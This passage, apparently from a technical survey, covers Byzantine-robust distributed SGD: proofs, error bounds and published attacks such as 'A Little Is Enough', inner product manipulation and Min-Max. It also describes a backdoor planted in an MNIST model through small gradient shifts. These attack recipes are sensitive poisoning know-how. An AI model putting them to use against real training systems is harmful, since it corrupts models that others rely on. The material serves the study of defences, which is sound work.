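Bᵢ alone would miss some attacks. Suppose a one-parameter model starts at x₁, near the minimum, and moves to either side of x₁ during training. A Byzantine worker could push the model right whenever it is to the right of x₁, and left whenever it is to the left. These errors have opposite signs and may cancel in Bᵢ. In Aᵢ each error is multiplied by xₜ − x₁, which also changes sign, so the products all have the same sign and add up.

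### How much harm a hidden worker can do

Byzantine workers can avoid removal by keeping their totals under the thresholds. Alistarh and colleagues prove that such a worker's Aᵢ is then at most 6DV√(TC) from the true value and its Bᵢ at most 10V√(TC). Its total harm over the run is therefore at most 16DV√(TC). With δn Byzantine workers, dividing by the n workers and T rounds gives an average harm of at most

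16 · δDV · √(C/T)

This bound shrinks to zero as T grows. In the example with 25 workers and 10,000 rounds, a worker that spreads its deviation evenly can differ from B_med by about 0.18V per round. Over a million rounds, it can differ by only 0.02V per round. Under a memoryless rule, by contrast, it could repeat an error of the same size in every round.

The bound also covers workers that the server eventually removes. The server runs its tests before each update, so the gradient that exposes a worker never enters the model, and the worker's earlier gradients had passed the same tests. The server can therefore continue training after a removal, whereas restarting each time would have cancelled the saving in computation.

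The test on the current gradient keeps any single update from being wildly wrong. The tests on the running totals cannot prevent this while the totals are still far below their thresholds.

### The convergence rate

Let x̄ be the average of the parameters over the run, and let L measure how quickly the gradient can change from point to point. With probability at least 1 − p, ByzantineSGD achieves

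f(x̄) − f(x*) ≤ O( LD²/T + DV√C/√(nT) + δDV√C/√T )

The term LD²/T would remain even with exact gradients and no Byzantine workers. The term with √(nT) is the ordinary noise of SGD with n workers. Byzantine workers add the term with δ, which also disappears in the long run, so the method has no error floor. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of rounds needed to reach an error of ε is

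T ≈ 1/ε + 1/(nε²) + δ²/ε²

If the loss is strongly convex with curvature at least μ, the server can run the algorithm in stages, halving D each time. The number of rounds then falls to about 1/μ + 1/(nμε) + δ²/(με).

In both cases, the Byzantine term equals the ordinary noise term when δ = 1/√n, for example with 5 Byzantine workers out of 25. Beyond that point, adding workers at the same δ helps less and less. If a fifth of the workers are Byzantine, going from 25 to 100 workers reduces 1/n + δ² from 0.08 to 0.05, whereas without Byzantine workers it would fall from 0.04 to 0.01.

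### No algorithm can do much better

Alistarh and colleagues also prove that every algorithm, with or without memory, needs at least on the order of 1/(nε²) + δ²/ε² gradients per worker on some convex problem. The proof of the δ² term uses a model with one parameter, which must lie between −D and D. The loss is a straight line with slope +ε/D or −ε/D, so its minimum is at one end of the range. To get within ε of the minimum, the server must choose the correct half of the range, so it must determine the sign of the slope.

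Honest workers report the slope plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation V. After T rounds, the average of one honest worker's reports has a standard deviation of V/√T. The possible averages form one bell curve if the slope is positive and another, 2ε/D away, if it is negative. While the two curves overlap almost completely, a fraction δ of Byzantine workers can make up the difference between them, so that the server receives the same mixture of records in both cases, however many workers there are. The server can tell the cases apart only when T reaches the order of δ²V²D²/ε². With slopes of ±0.001, V = 1 and 5 per cent of workers Byzantine, it cannot do so for about 4,350 rounds.

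The proof covers Byzantine fractions below 0.1, and larger fractions only make the problem harder. Yin and colleagues had used essentially the same construction for strongly convex losses, and the extension to other convex losses was new.

The next table compares the complexity per worker, again omitting constants and logarithms. The last column is for 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, with ε = 0.01 and a one-parameter model. The median row uses Yin and colleagues' result as translated in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

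| Method | Examples per worker | Gradients per worker | Gradients in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD without Byzantine workers | 1/ε + 1/(nε²) | the same | 500 |
| ByzantineSGD | 1/ε + 1/(nε²) + δ²/ε² | the same | 900 |
| Coordinate-wise median of full local gradients | 1 + d/(nε²) + δ²/ε² | 1/ε times as many | 80,100 |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | 1/(nε²) + δ²/ε² | the same | 800 |

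The two robust methods need similar numbers of examples when d = 1. ByzantineSGD's error of δ/√T has the same form as the δ/√N of Yin and colleagues' method, but Yin and colleagues' method reuses all N examples in every round, while ByzantineSGD uses each example once. The factor d, which comes largely from taking a separate median for each coordinate, widens the gap between the methods for larger models.

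"Optimal" here refers to the value of the loss. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, restate the strongly convex results in terms of gradient size. By that measure, ByzantineSGD needs L/μ times as many gradients as the 2018 lower bound, a factor that can be large when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Shi and colleagues also point out that the 2018 analysis applies only when all workers draw from the same data.

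### Bounded noise and convex losses

The assumption that no honest error ever exceeds V is strict, and Karimireddy and colleagues object that it excludes even normally distributed noise. Normal noise is probably a minor problem, because errors larger than a modest multiple of V are so rare that allowing for them adds only a logarithmic factor. Noise with occasional very large values is more serious, because a single extreme gradient could push an honest worker over the 4V threshold, and the server would never readmit it.

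The hard limit also makes the defender's task easier. If every honest vector has length at most r, the server can shorten any longer vector to length r before averaging. The Byzantine workers can then move the average by about δr, a squared error of δ²r². Karimireddy and colleagues show that when only the variance is bounded, by r², a squared error of order δr² is unavoidable in a single round. For δ = 0.2, that is 0.2r² instead of 0.04r². So the δ² in ByzantineSGD's rate depends partly on the noise assumption, and a method with a worse rate under weaker assumptions is not necessarily a worse method. In the conference version of *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Alistarh and colleagues asked whether weaker assumptions would allow similar results or make the problem provably harder.

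The convexity assumption is the greater obstacle in practice, because neural network losses are not convex. Without convexity, the inequality that justifies Aᵢ and Bᵢ fails, so small totals no longer guarantee little harm. The 2018 work contained no experiments. Alistarh and colleagues expected the checks to add little overhead in practice but left testing to future work.

### A short attack on a neural network

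The same three researchers and Faeze Ebrahimian later tested the algorithm outside its convex setting. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020), they trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. Training with only the six honest workers' gradients gave an accuracy of 91.7 per cent.

Their attack works because the totals cover the whole run. The thresholds must allow for the deviation that an honest worker accumulates by the end of training, but a Byzantine worker doesn't have to spread its deviation evenly. In the earlier example with a threshold of 1,780V, a worker could deviate by 4V in the same direction for about 445 consecutive rounds and behave honestly for the other 9,555.

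Allen-Zhu and colleagues first ran ordinary SGD to measure how far an honest worker's total strays. They then had the Byzantine workers concentrate that much deviation into five consecutive epochs, or passes through the training data, by multiplying their gradients by −5. Ignoring noise, six honest gradients and four Byzantine ones average to (6 − 20)/10 = −1.4 times the true gradient, so the loss rises faster than it would normally fall. The algorithm did not detect the attackers during the five epochs.

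| Attack begins | Result |
|---|---|
| By epoch 75 | the weights diverge within one epoch |
| Epochs 80–115, after the first cut in the learning rate | accuracy falls to 10 per cent, the level of random guessing, within one epoch, and training diverges completely within three |
| Epochs 120–155, after the second cut | accuracy falls to 11 per cent within two epochs and never recovers above 40 per cent |

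The result does not contradict the theorem. In a convex problem, the server keeps the model within D of its starting point, later honest gradients move it back towards the minimum, and averaging the parameters over the run reduces the effect of a short disturbance. A neural network may not recover from the same disturbance. Allen-Zhu and colleagues attributed the weakness to the lack of time windows, and their algorithm, SafeguardSGD, resets its totals at regular intervals.

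## Attacks that hide in the noise, 2019

Krum, the medians and Bulyan rely on the assumption that a Byzantine worker must send an unusual vector to do serious damage. Early in 2019, two groups published attacks that break this assumption by exploiting gradient noise. Under these attacks, the server's update stays in or near the range of the honest gradients, but it is wrong in the same direction in every round, so the errors add up.

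In the seven-worker example, the honest workers send 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.15 and 1.35, which average 1.0. The two Byzantine workers could already mislead Krum by copying the highest honest value, but they do slightly more damage by copying the lowest. If both send 0.6, the server cannot identify the honest one of the three identical values from this round alone. The median is then 0.9, and Krum returns 0.6. Each 0.6 has two neighbours at distance zero and a third at distance 0.3, which gives it the lowest Krum score, 0.09.

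### A Little Is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, extended this idea to models with many parameters. For each coordinate k, the attackers compute the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of the honest values. Every Byzantine worker then sends the same vector:

μₖ + z · σₖ, for every coordinate k

The shift can also go the other way, and *FedSECA* (2024) writes the attack with a minus sign. The attackers' main decision is how large to make z. If z is too small, the attack does little harm, and if it is too large, a robust rule discards the values.

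Baruch and colleagues chose z so that the attackers' value becomes the median. With 25 workers, the median is the 13th value in order. Five Byzantine workers therefore need eight honest workers further out than themselves, which *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) calls "supporters". Eight is 40 per cent of the 20 honest workers. In a normal distribution, 40 per cent of values lie more than 0.25 standard deviations above the mean, so z is 0.25. In general, the attackers need s supporters, and z follows from s:

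s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − b

Φ(z) = (n − b − s) / (n − b)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The table gives the results for 25 workers.

| Byzantine workers | Supporters needed | Share of honest workers | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 of 20 | 40% | 0.25 |
| 8 | 5 of 17 | 29% | 0.54 |
| 11 | 2 of 14 | 14% | 1.07 |
| 12 | 1 of 13 | 8% | 1.43 |

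Karimireddy and colleagues give the value for 11 Byzantine workers as about 1.06. The attackers do not get the supporters they need in every coordinate, because the number of honest values beyond a given point varies by chance. If the noise is normally distributed, the median reaches or passes the attackers' value in about 58 per cent of coordinates with 5 Byzantine workers, and in about 61 per cent with 11.

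The first version of *A Little Is Enough* divided by n instead of n − b, which counted the attackers among the possible supporters. For 24 Byzantine workers out of 50, it gave a z of 1.75, while the formula above gives 1.43. Allen-Zhu and colleagues used about 1.5 for the same case.

A more extreme value would move the ordinary median at least as far but would fail against other rules. Baruch and colleagues targeted a variant of the trimmed mean, also used as Bulyan's last step, that averages the n − 2b values closest to the median. In the seven-worker example, the formula again gives a z of 0.25. The standard deviation of the honest values is also about 0.25, so the attackers send roughly 0.94.

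| Rule | Both attackers send 0.6 | Both attackers send 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Krum | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Average of the three values closest to the median | 1.02 | 0.93 |

The last rule discards both attackers when they send 0.6 but includes both when they send 0.94.

Krum is especially vulnerable in high dimensions. An honest gradient has a random error in every coordinate, so it typically lies at a distance σ from the mean. The attackers' vector lies at a distance zσ, which is a quarter as far when z = 0.25. The squared distance between two honest gradients is about 2σ², but between an honest gradient and the attackers' vector it is about 1.06σ². With 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, each Krum score is the sum of 18 squared distances. An attacker's score is about 15σ² and an honest worker's is about 31σ², so Krum selects an attacker.

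### Why repetition matters

In one round, the shift is about as large as ordinary noise. The average of 20 honest gradients has a standard deviation of about 0.22σₖ in each coordinate, while an attack by 5 Byzantine workers moves the median by about 0.25σₖ. Over 100 rounds, the honest errors partly cancel and add up to about 2.2σₖ, but the attackers' errors add up to 25σₖ. Over 10,000 rounds, the honest errors add up to 22σₖ and the attackers' to 2,500σₖ.

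As the model moves away from a minimum, the true gradient grows and pushes it back, so the drift may eventually stop. In a simple bowl-shaped loss, the model settles where the true gradient exactly offsets the shift, which leaves the gradient with a length of about zσ instead of zero. A smaller learning rate slows the drift but does not change where it ends. Karimireddy and colleagues later proved that every permutation-invariant method has an error floor of this kind.

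### Inner product manipulation

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, attacked the direction of the update. To lower the loss, the update F must have a positive inner product with the true gradient, but most guarantees for per-round rules only limit the distance between the two. If that distance is at most r, then

⟨F, ∇f(x)⟩ ≥ ‖∇f(x)‖ · (‖∇f(x)‖ − r)

The right-hand side is positive only while the gradient is longer than r. The gradient shrinks during training but the noise remains, so the same error can eventually reverse the update.

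Suppose the true gradient in the seven-worker example falls from 1.0 to 0.1 and the noise stays the same. Every value is then 0.9 lower. The honest workers send −0.3, 0, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.45, and both Byzantine workers send −0.3. Krum now returns −0.3. Its error is still 0.4, but the model moves uphill. The median is 0, so under that rule the model stops moving.

In the attack of Xie and colleagues, every Byzantine worker sends the honest average, reversed and multiplied by a positive number ε:

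−ε · (average of the honest gradients)

Plain averaging is fairly resistant to small values of ε. With 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, the average reverses direction only if ε is greater than 4. Robust rules can fail at much smaller values, and the attacker's best choice of ε depends on the rule.

Against the coordinate-wise median, the attackers use a large ε to put their values beyond all the honest ones. If 12 of 25 workers are Byzantine, the median is the most extreme of the 13 honest values on the attackers' side. Xie and colleagues prove that the median's expected value has the wrong sign whenever the true gradient in that coordinate is smaller than σₖ/√(n − b − 1), or 0.29σₖ here. Their bound holds for any noise distribution, but for normal noise the expected extreme of 13 values is about 1.67σₖ from the mean, so the attack works much earlier in training.

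The attackers use a small ε against Krum. Their vectors are identical and close to zero, which is near the middle of the honest gradients when noise is large. Xie and colleagues give an example with six honest values (0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5) and three Byzantine values of −0.1. The honest average is about 0.22, but Krum returns −0.1.

Their theorem for Krum needs many workers. It assumes n = 2b + 3 and requires

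n − b > 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2

This means at least 39 workers for ε = 1 and at least 1,767 for ε = 0.1. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the attack worked with 25 workers in experiments.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both attacks as the honest average plus a multiple of an attack vector. That vector is the negative standard deviation in *A Little Is Enough* and the negative average gradient in inner product manipulation.

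### What the experiments found

Baruch and colleagues trained small neural networks with 51 workers. Without an attack, accuracy was 96.1 per cent on MNIST and 59.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. They first shifted every worker's values to see how large an error had to be to reduce accuracy. A shift of one standard deviation reduced it to 82.4 per cent on MNIST and 20.9 per cent on CIFAR-10.

They then ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the workers Byzantine and z = 1. They report the drop in accuracy relative to the original accuracy, so the last column of the table is calculated from those figures.

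| Rule | Relative loss of accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean (values closest to the median) | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

Plain averaging did best because it diluted the attackers' values with those of all the honest workers. The robust rules increased the attackers' influence by selecting their vectors and discarding honest ones. The methods ranked in the same order on MNIST, with 12 Byzantine workers and z = 1.5. Bulyan selects 27 of the 51 vectors before its last step, and 12 of those 27 could be Byzantine. Krum uses only one worker's vector, so a few attackers are enough to harm it. With 5 per cent of workers Byzantine, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by a third.

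These shifts were larger than the derivation allows. The formula gives a z of about 0.28 for 10 Byzantine workers out of 51, and 0.36 for 12. The experiments therefore show that the rules fail against shifts of 1 to 1.5 standard deviations, but not how much damage the calculated z would do. Karimireddy and colleagues may also have used too large a shift. Their appendix lists a z of 1.06 and 11 Byzantine workers, but the main text gives 5 for this attack. With 5, the shift would be about four times what the formula allows.

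Baruch and colleagues also used small shifts to plant backdoors. With 12 Byzantine workers and shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations, they trained the MNIST model to label any image with a bright square in one corner as a zero. Under each of the three robust rules, the backdoor worked on at least 99.9 per cent of test images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point, so monitoring test accuracy alone would probably not have revealed the attack.

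Xie and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, using 25 workers and mini-batches of 50 images. They ran each experiment ten times and began the attack only after training had made some progress. In each round, they replaced a random set of honest gradients with Byzantine ones. They plotted the results as training curves and did not report accuracy losses as numbers.

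| Rule | Byzantine workers | Training failed or stalled | Defence held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 12 of 25 | ε = 0, 0.1 and 10 | ε = −10 |
| Krum | 11 of 25 | ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 | ε = 10 |

Earlier tests had missed these weaknesses. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against a reversed gradient, but they used a very long one, which Krum handles well. Yin and colleagues had relabelled training images. Xie and colleagues think this probably put Byzantine values on both sides of the honest ones, so their effects on the median largely cancelled out.

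### What the attackers need

Both attacks depend on gradient noise. In *A Little Is Enough*, the shift an attacker can cause is proportional to the standard deviation of the honest gradients, so increasing the mini-batch from 32 images to 3,200 would make the shift ten times smaller. Karimireddy and colleagues chose batches of 32 partly because small batches make both attacks harder to resist.

Krum's guarantee holds only while the noise is small relative to the true gradient, and the attacks work when that condition fails, so they do not disprove the earlier theorems. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted *A Little Is Enough*, one reviewer asked whether the paper's message was a tautology, since it showed that defences fail outside their assumptions. The objection is right about the theorems, but ordinary training usually violates their assumptions, at least in its later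 stages. The meta-reviewer called the attack a useful contribution and asked for a clearer threat model.

The attackers also need many colluders against the median. With 25 workers, the possible shift is 1.43 standard deviations if 12 are Byzantine, 0.25 if 5 are, and zero if only one is. Against Krum, however, one well-placed vector can be enough.

Knowing the aggregation rule matters more for inner product manipulation than for the attack by Baruch and colleagues, because a large ε works against the median but fails against Krum. Baruch and colleagues sent the same kind of vector against every rule they tested. Neither attack requires very large vectors or differences between the honest workers' data. The attackers also don't need to be the same workers in every round, at least when the server keeps no records.

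Baruch and colleagues overstated their result by claiming that their attack defeats all existing defences and that all of these defences process each round separately. ByzantineSGD had appeared the year before, although its guarantee covered only convex losses. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that they had also omitted DRACO (2018), which has several workers repeat the same computations and does not rely on honest gradients being close together.

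### Later attacks on single rounds

The 2019 attacks use a fixed scale throughout training, as *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) points out. Later attacks adjust the scale in each round. Minghong Fang and colleagues designed one that requires knowledge of the server's defence. In *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic.

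Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr proposed two attacks in 2021 that do not need this knowledge. In Min-Max, the attackers start from the honest average and move in a chosen direction until their distance from the farthest honest vector equals the largest distance between any two honest vectors. In the seven-worker example, the largest honest distance is 0.75, from 0.6 to 1.35, so attackers who want a low value send 0.6. Min-Sum instead limits the sum of the squared distances to the honest vectors.

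In high dimensions, if honest errors are independent and similar in size, Min-Max allows a shift of about σ, however many attackers there are. This is four times the shift that *A Little Is Enough* allows with 5 Byzantine workers out of 25. Baruch and colleagues used a shift of the same size on CIFAR-10, so the Min-Max bound helps explain why their attack worked there even though the shift exceeded the limit given by their formula.

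The newer attacks are not always more damaging. Liu and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10 with data divided unequally among the workers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Attack | MultiKrum | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough* | 57.9 | 49.2 | 53.9 |
| Inner product manipulation | 47.6 | 51.7 | 55.4 |
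| Min-Max | 59.4 | 57.3 | 60.2 |
| Min-Sum | 55.5 | 52.3 | 54.6 |

One of the 2019 attacks did the most damage in each column, although some of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

### How much must an attacker know?

The formulas for both attacks use the average of the honest gradients, which a real attacker may be unable to see. Baruch and colleagues argued that their attackers don't need to see it. If all workers draw from the same data, the attackers can compute honest gradients themselves and estimate the mean and standard deviation from those. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that the submitted paper did not say whether the 12 attackers in the experiments had used only their own data, and asked how many workers would be a representative sample.

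A rough calculation supports the argument of Baruch and colleagues. If five attackers average their own five gradients, their estimate of the mean is off by about 0.45σ, which is more than the intended shift of 0.25σ. But the error changes randomly from round to round and partly cancels, while the shift does not. The resulting vector is about 0.51σ from the true gradient, half as far as a typical honest gradient, so Krum would still favour it. Their estimate would be less reliable if the workers held different data or if there were few workers. *FedSECA* found the usual formula for z ineffective in training among a small number of institutions, and set z by trial instead.

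Researchers have continued to assume well-informed attackers. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) tests its defence with both 2019 attacks and lets the attackers see every message between the server and the honest workers. *Bant* (2026), by Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, also assumes that Byzantine workers can access everyone else's computations. This assumption is sensible for proving that a defence is safe, but it makes experiments a poor guide to the damage real attackers would cause.

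Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, note that some researchers think the severity of Byzantine attacks has been overstated, partly because the attacks often assume that the attacker knows so much. Yue and colleagues still warn against treating existing defences as secure. Their own attack, Trapsetter, reduced test accuracy by a further 8 to 10 per cent compared with earlier attacks.

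## The proof that memoryless rules cannot converge, 2020–2026

The 2019 attacks beat particular rules, so a better memoryless rule might still have withstood them. Karimireddy and colleagues ruled this out in a paper released in December 2020 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2021. They proved that for any server that ignores which worker sent what in earlier rounds, there is a simple training problem on which Byzantine workers can keep it away from the minimum, however long it trains.

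### Permutation invariance

Imagine a table with one row for each round and one column for each worker, in which every cell holds the gradient that the worker sent in that round. An algorithm is permutation invariant if its output stays the same when the entries within each row change places, with a different shuffle π for every row:

ALG(row 1, …, row T) = ALG(π₁(row 1), …, π_T(row T))

Suppose worker A sends 5 in two successive rounds while workers B and C send 0. A permutation-invariant algorithm must give the same output if B sends the second 5 and A sends 0 in that round. A server that keeps a tally for each worker can tell the two cases apart.

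The separate shuffle for each row is essential, because ByzantineSGD also gives the same result if the workers swap names once, before training begins. But if they swap names in every round, its running totals mix gradients from different workers and no longer track any one worker.

Karimireddy and colleagues argue that every memoryless method is permutation invariant, because a worker's label carries no information within a single round. Krum, the medians, the trimmed mean and Bulyan are all permutation invariant. A rule that always copied worker 7 would technically be an exception, since it depends on labels without needing memory, but it would fail completely if worker 7 were Byzantine.

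The definition also covers many algorithms that have a memory. The theorem still applies if the server stores every gradient it has received, averages its own past updates or clips around the previous one, as long as it does not link a worker's messages across rounds.

### The theorem

Theorem II of Karimireddy and colleagues concerns strongly convex losses with curvature μ, the easiest kind to minimise. For any permutation-invariant algorithm, and for n large enough that

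δn ≥ 4(1 + ln T)

there is a problem with gradient noise of at most σ² on which the algorithm's output x̂ after T rounds satisfies

E[f(x̂)] − f(x*) ≥ c · δσ²/μ

where c is a constant that does not depend on T. All honest workers draw from the same data, and the same workers are Byzantine throughout.

### The proof

The proof constructs two problems, each with a one-parameter model, that produce the same unordered messages but have different minima. Let q = δ/6 and G = σ√q.

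**The first problem has no Byzantine workers.** Its loss is f₁(x) = μx²/2 − Gx, which has its minimum at G/μ. In each round, every worker independently sends

- μx − σ/√q with probability q
- μx with probability 1 − q

The average of these gradients is μx − σ√q, which equals the true gradient μx − G. Their variance is σ²(1 − q), so the noise stays within the limit. The workers are honest, but most of the time they send a slightly wrong gradient, and rare, large corrections bring the average back to the true gradient.

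In the second problem, b = δn workers are Byzantine. The loss is f₂(x) = μx²/2, which has its minimum at 0. The honest workers always send the exact gradient, μx. In each round, the Byzantine workers draw a random number C from the distribution of the number of large gradients in the first problem. C of them then send μx − σ/√q, and the others send μx.

**The imitation rarely fails.** It fails only when C is greater than b, because there are then too few Byzantine workers to send all the large gradients. C follows a binomial distribution with mean m = nq = δn/6, so it would have to exceed six times its mean. Chernoff's bound, a standard limit on such deviations, gives

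Pr[C > (1 + γ)m] ≤ exp(−γm/2), for γ ≥ 2

With γ = 5, the chance of failure in one round is at most exp(−5δn/12). If δn ≥ 4(1 + ln T), this is less than 1/(2T). The imitation therefore succeeds in all T rounds with probability at least one half.

**The server must give the same answer to both problems.** While the imitation succeeds, the two problems produce the same list of gradients in each round, apart from the order. The algorithm ignores the order, so it makes the same update, asks for gradients at the same next point and eventually returns the same x̂. Its excess loss is μ(x̂ − G/μ)²/2 in the first problem and μx̂²/2 in the second. The average of the two is smallest when x̂ lies halfway between the minima, where each equals

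G²/(8μ) = δσ²/(48μ)

Since the imitation succeeds at least half the time, the expected excess loss in at least one problem is δσ²/(96μ) or more. ∎

Karimireddy and colleagues leave out the last constants and state that the error is of order δσ²/(6μ). In their printed proof, they write δ instead of q (their δ̃) in the Byzantine workers' gradient and reverse one inequality, but neither mistake affects the result.

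### The proof in numbers

If σ = μ = 1, δ = 0.2 and T = 1,000, the condition requires 4 × 7.9 = 31.6 Byzantine workers, or about 160 workers in total.

| | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine workers | none | 32 of 160 |
| Position of the minimum | 0.18 | 0 |
| Usual gradient | x | x |
| Rare gradient | x − 5.48 | x − 5.48 |
| Rare gradients per round, on average | 5.3 | 5.3 |
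| Rare gradients per worker in 1,000 rounds | about 33 from every worker | about 167 from each Byzantine worker, none from honest workers |

Plain averaging includes the rare gradients, so it reaches the minimum of the first problem but ends up 0.18 from the minimum of the second. The median, Krum and the trimmed mean discard the rare gradients, so they reach the minimum of the second problem but end up 0.18 from the minimum of the first. Each rule has an excess loss of about 0.017 on the problem whose minimum it misses. A server that converged to the midpoint, 0.09, would reduce the worst-case excess loss to about 0.004, but no permutation-invariant algorithm can do much better on both problems.

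The last row of the table shows why a record for each worker helps. In the first problem, the number of rare gradients per worker has a standard deviation of about 5.7, so a count of 167 would be more than 20 standard deviations above the mean. The server doesn't have to wait for 1,000 rounds. After 30 rounds, about 58 of the 160 workers would not yet have sent a rare gradient in the first problem, compared with at least 128 in the second.

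The server also does not need to know in advance what the rare gradients look like. It can subtract x from each gradient, average the remainders for each worker over the whole run, and take the median of the 160 averages. In the first problem, every worker's average is near −0.18, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. In the second, the honest averages are exactly 0 and the Byzantine ones are near −0.91. The median is therefore correct in both problems. Taking the median before averaging over time gives 0 in both, which is wrong for the first.

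More rounds make each worker's average more precise, but for a permutation-invariant server the ambiguity stays the same in every round. So the lower bound of Alistarh and colleagues, which also applies to defences with memory, shrinks as T grows, while the bound in Theorem II does not.

### How far the theorem reaches

Karimireddy and colleagues write in their abstract that time-coupled attacks eventually lead to "divergence", but their theorem proves only a weaker result, an error floor. When μ is fixed, the two minima are a fixed distance apart, and the proof does not show the model moving further away as training continues.

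The excess loss grows without limit as μ approaches zero. With μ = 0.01 instead of 1, the minima in the example are 18 apart, and the smallest possible worst-case excess loss is 100 times larger. The squared length of the gradient at the midpoint is δσ²/24 in both cases. The lower bound on E‖∇f(x)‖², the usual measure for neural networks, is therefore of order δσ² and does not depend on μ. The printed theorem also allows μ = 0, but the construction works only for positive μ, because at μ = 0 the first loss is a straight line with no minimum.

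These constants are low because they hold for every rule. For δ = 0.2, the squared gradient at the midpoint is about 0.008σ². With the same Byzantine fraction, the attack in *A Little Is Enough* shifts the median by about 0.25σ, which would leave a squared gradient of about 0.06σ². The theorem proves that the floor cannot be zero, but its bound is a poor estimate of how well a particular rule will perform.

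The result shows that each memoryless algorithm fails on at least one problem, which may differ between algorithms, not that every such algorithm fails on every problem. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, correctly avoid the stronger claim. But they describe the result as a limitation under heterogeneous data, meaning data that differ between workers, and the proof needs no such differences. *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (2023), which extends the subject to a class of problems that includes two-player games, states correctly that the failure occurs even when all honest workers have the same function. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) states the result in terms of accuracy, saying that permutation-invariant algorithms cannot provably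 reach every accuracy one might choose in advance.

The floor depends on gradient noise. If σ = 0 and the workers have the same data, every honest worker sends the same vector, and the server can identify it by majority vote without memory.

The condition on n is less restrictive than it looks. Dorfman and colleagues note that the bound applies when the number of Byzantine workers is logarithmic in the number of rounds. Extending the example from 1,000 rounds to a million raises the number of workers needed only from about 160 to about 300. The logarithm arises because, in a long enough run of the first problem, some round will contain more rare gradients than b workers could have sent, which reveals which problem the workers are solving.

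A different pair of problems avoids this. Suppose 20 of 25 workers are honest and each sends μx + σ or μx − σ. Honest workers choose the plus sign 40 per cent of the time in one problem and 50 per cent in the other, so the true gradients differ by 0.2σ. In the 50 per cent problem, the five Byzantine workers always send the minus sign. In the 40 per cent problem, they see the honest messages and add between zero and five plus signs, so that the total number of plus signs has the same distribution in both problems. The server then cannot use unordered messages to tell which problem it is solving, however many rounds it waits.

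The assumption that the same workers are Byzantine in every round matters more. If a different set could be Byzantine in each round of the original proof's second problem, the attacker could pick the senders of the rare gradients at random from all 160 workers. Each worker would then send about 33 of them in 1,000 rounds, just as in the first problem, and a defence could learn nothing from the tallies. The lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues would then apply to defences with memory too.

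### Larger batches instead of memory

A server without memory can lower the error floor by having workers use larger batches. If each worker averages N gradients, the floor falls by a factor of N. The floor stays above zero for any fixed N, so N has to grow as the target error shrinks.

The number of gradients each worker must compute depends on the type of loss. The figure of T² from Dorfman and colleagues assumes that training still takes T rounds. It follows from their bound for convex losses, which includes the length of the bias that Byzantine workers cause. To match the 1/√T rate of ordinary SGD, this bias must also fall to 1/√T, which requires N to be proportional to T.

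Their bound for non-convex losses contains the square of the bias instead, which makes large batches much cheaper. Let Δ be the excess loss at the start and L the limit on how quickly the gradient changes. With a learning rate of 1/L and a κ-robust rule, two of their lemmas together give, after K rounds,

average of E‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2LΔ/K + 2σ²(κ + 1/n)/N

To bring this down to ε, it is enough to make each term ε/2. That takes K = 4LΔ/ε rounds with batches of N = 4σ²(κ + 1/n)/ε, so each worker computes KN gradients in total:

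16 · LΔσ²(κ + 1/n)/ε²

For example, let L = Δ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, with 25 workers and κ = 1/3, the lowest value possible when 5 of them are Byzantine. Training then takes 400 rounds with batches of about 150, or 60,000 gradients per worker.

The total grows as 1/ε², the same order that Karimireddy and colleagues prove for worker momentum. Shi and colleagues show that, for non-convex losses, no method in the broad class they study can improve on this order. So if the aim is a stationary point of a non-convex loss, large batches need not waste computation, and they reduce the rounds of communication between workers and server. Memory has a clearer advantage when the loss is convex and the aim is a low loss. Alistarh and colleagues found that in this case it reduces the number of gradients from about 1/ε³ to 1/ε².

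These comparisons ignore constants and assume the server can choose the batch size for a known target. Dorfman and colleagues also propose a compromise that varies the batch size at random from round to round and needs about T log T gradients per worker.

Batch size still matters when a defence has memory. *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) examines how to divide a fixed number of gradients between more rounds and larger batches when workers use momentum. In theory, the best batch size increases with δ. The experiments used eight workers and 160 passes through 50,000 training examples, with batches of 32 to 1,024 per worker. The best batch size increased as the number of Byzantine workers rose from zero to one to three.

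### Clean data at the server

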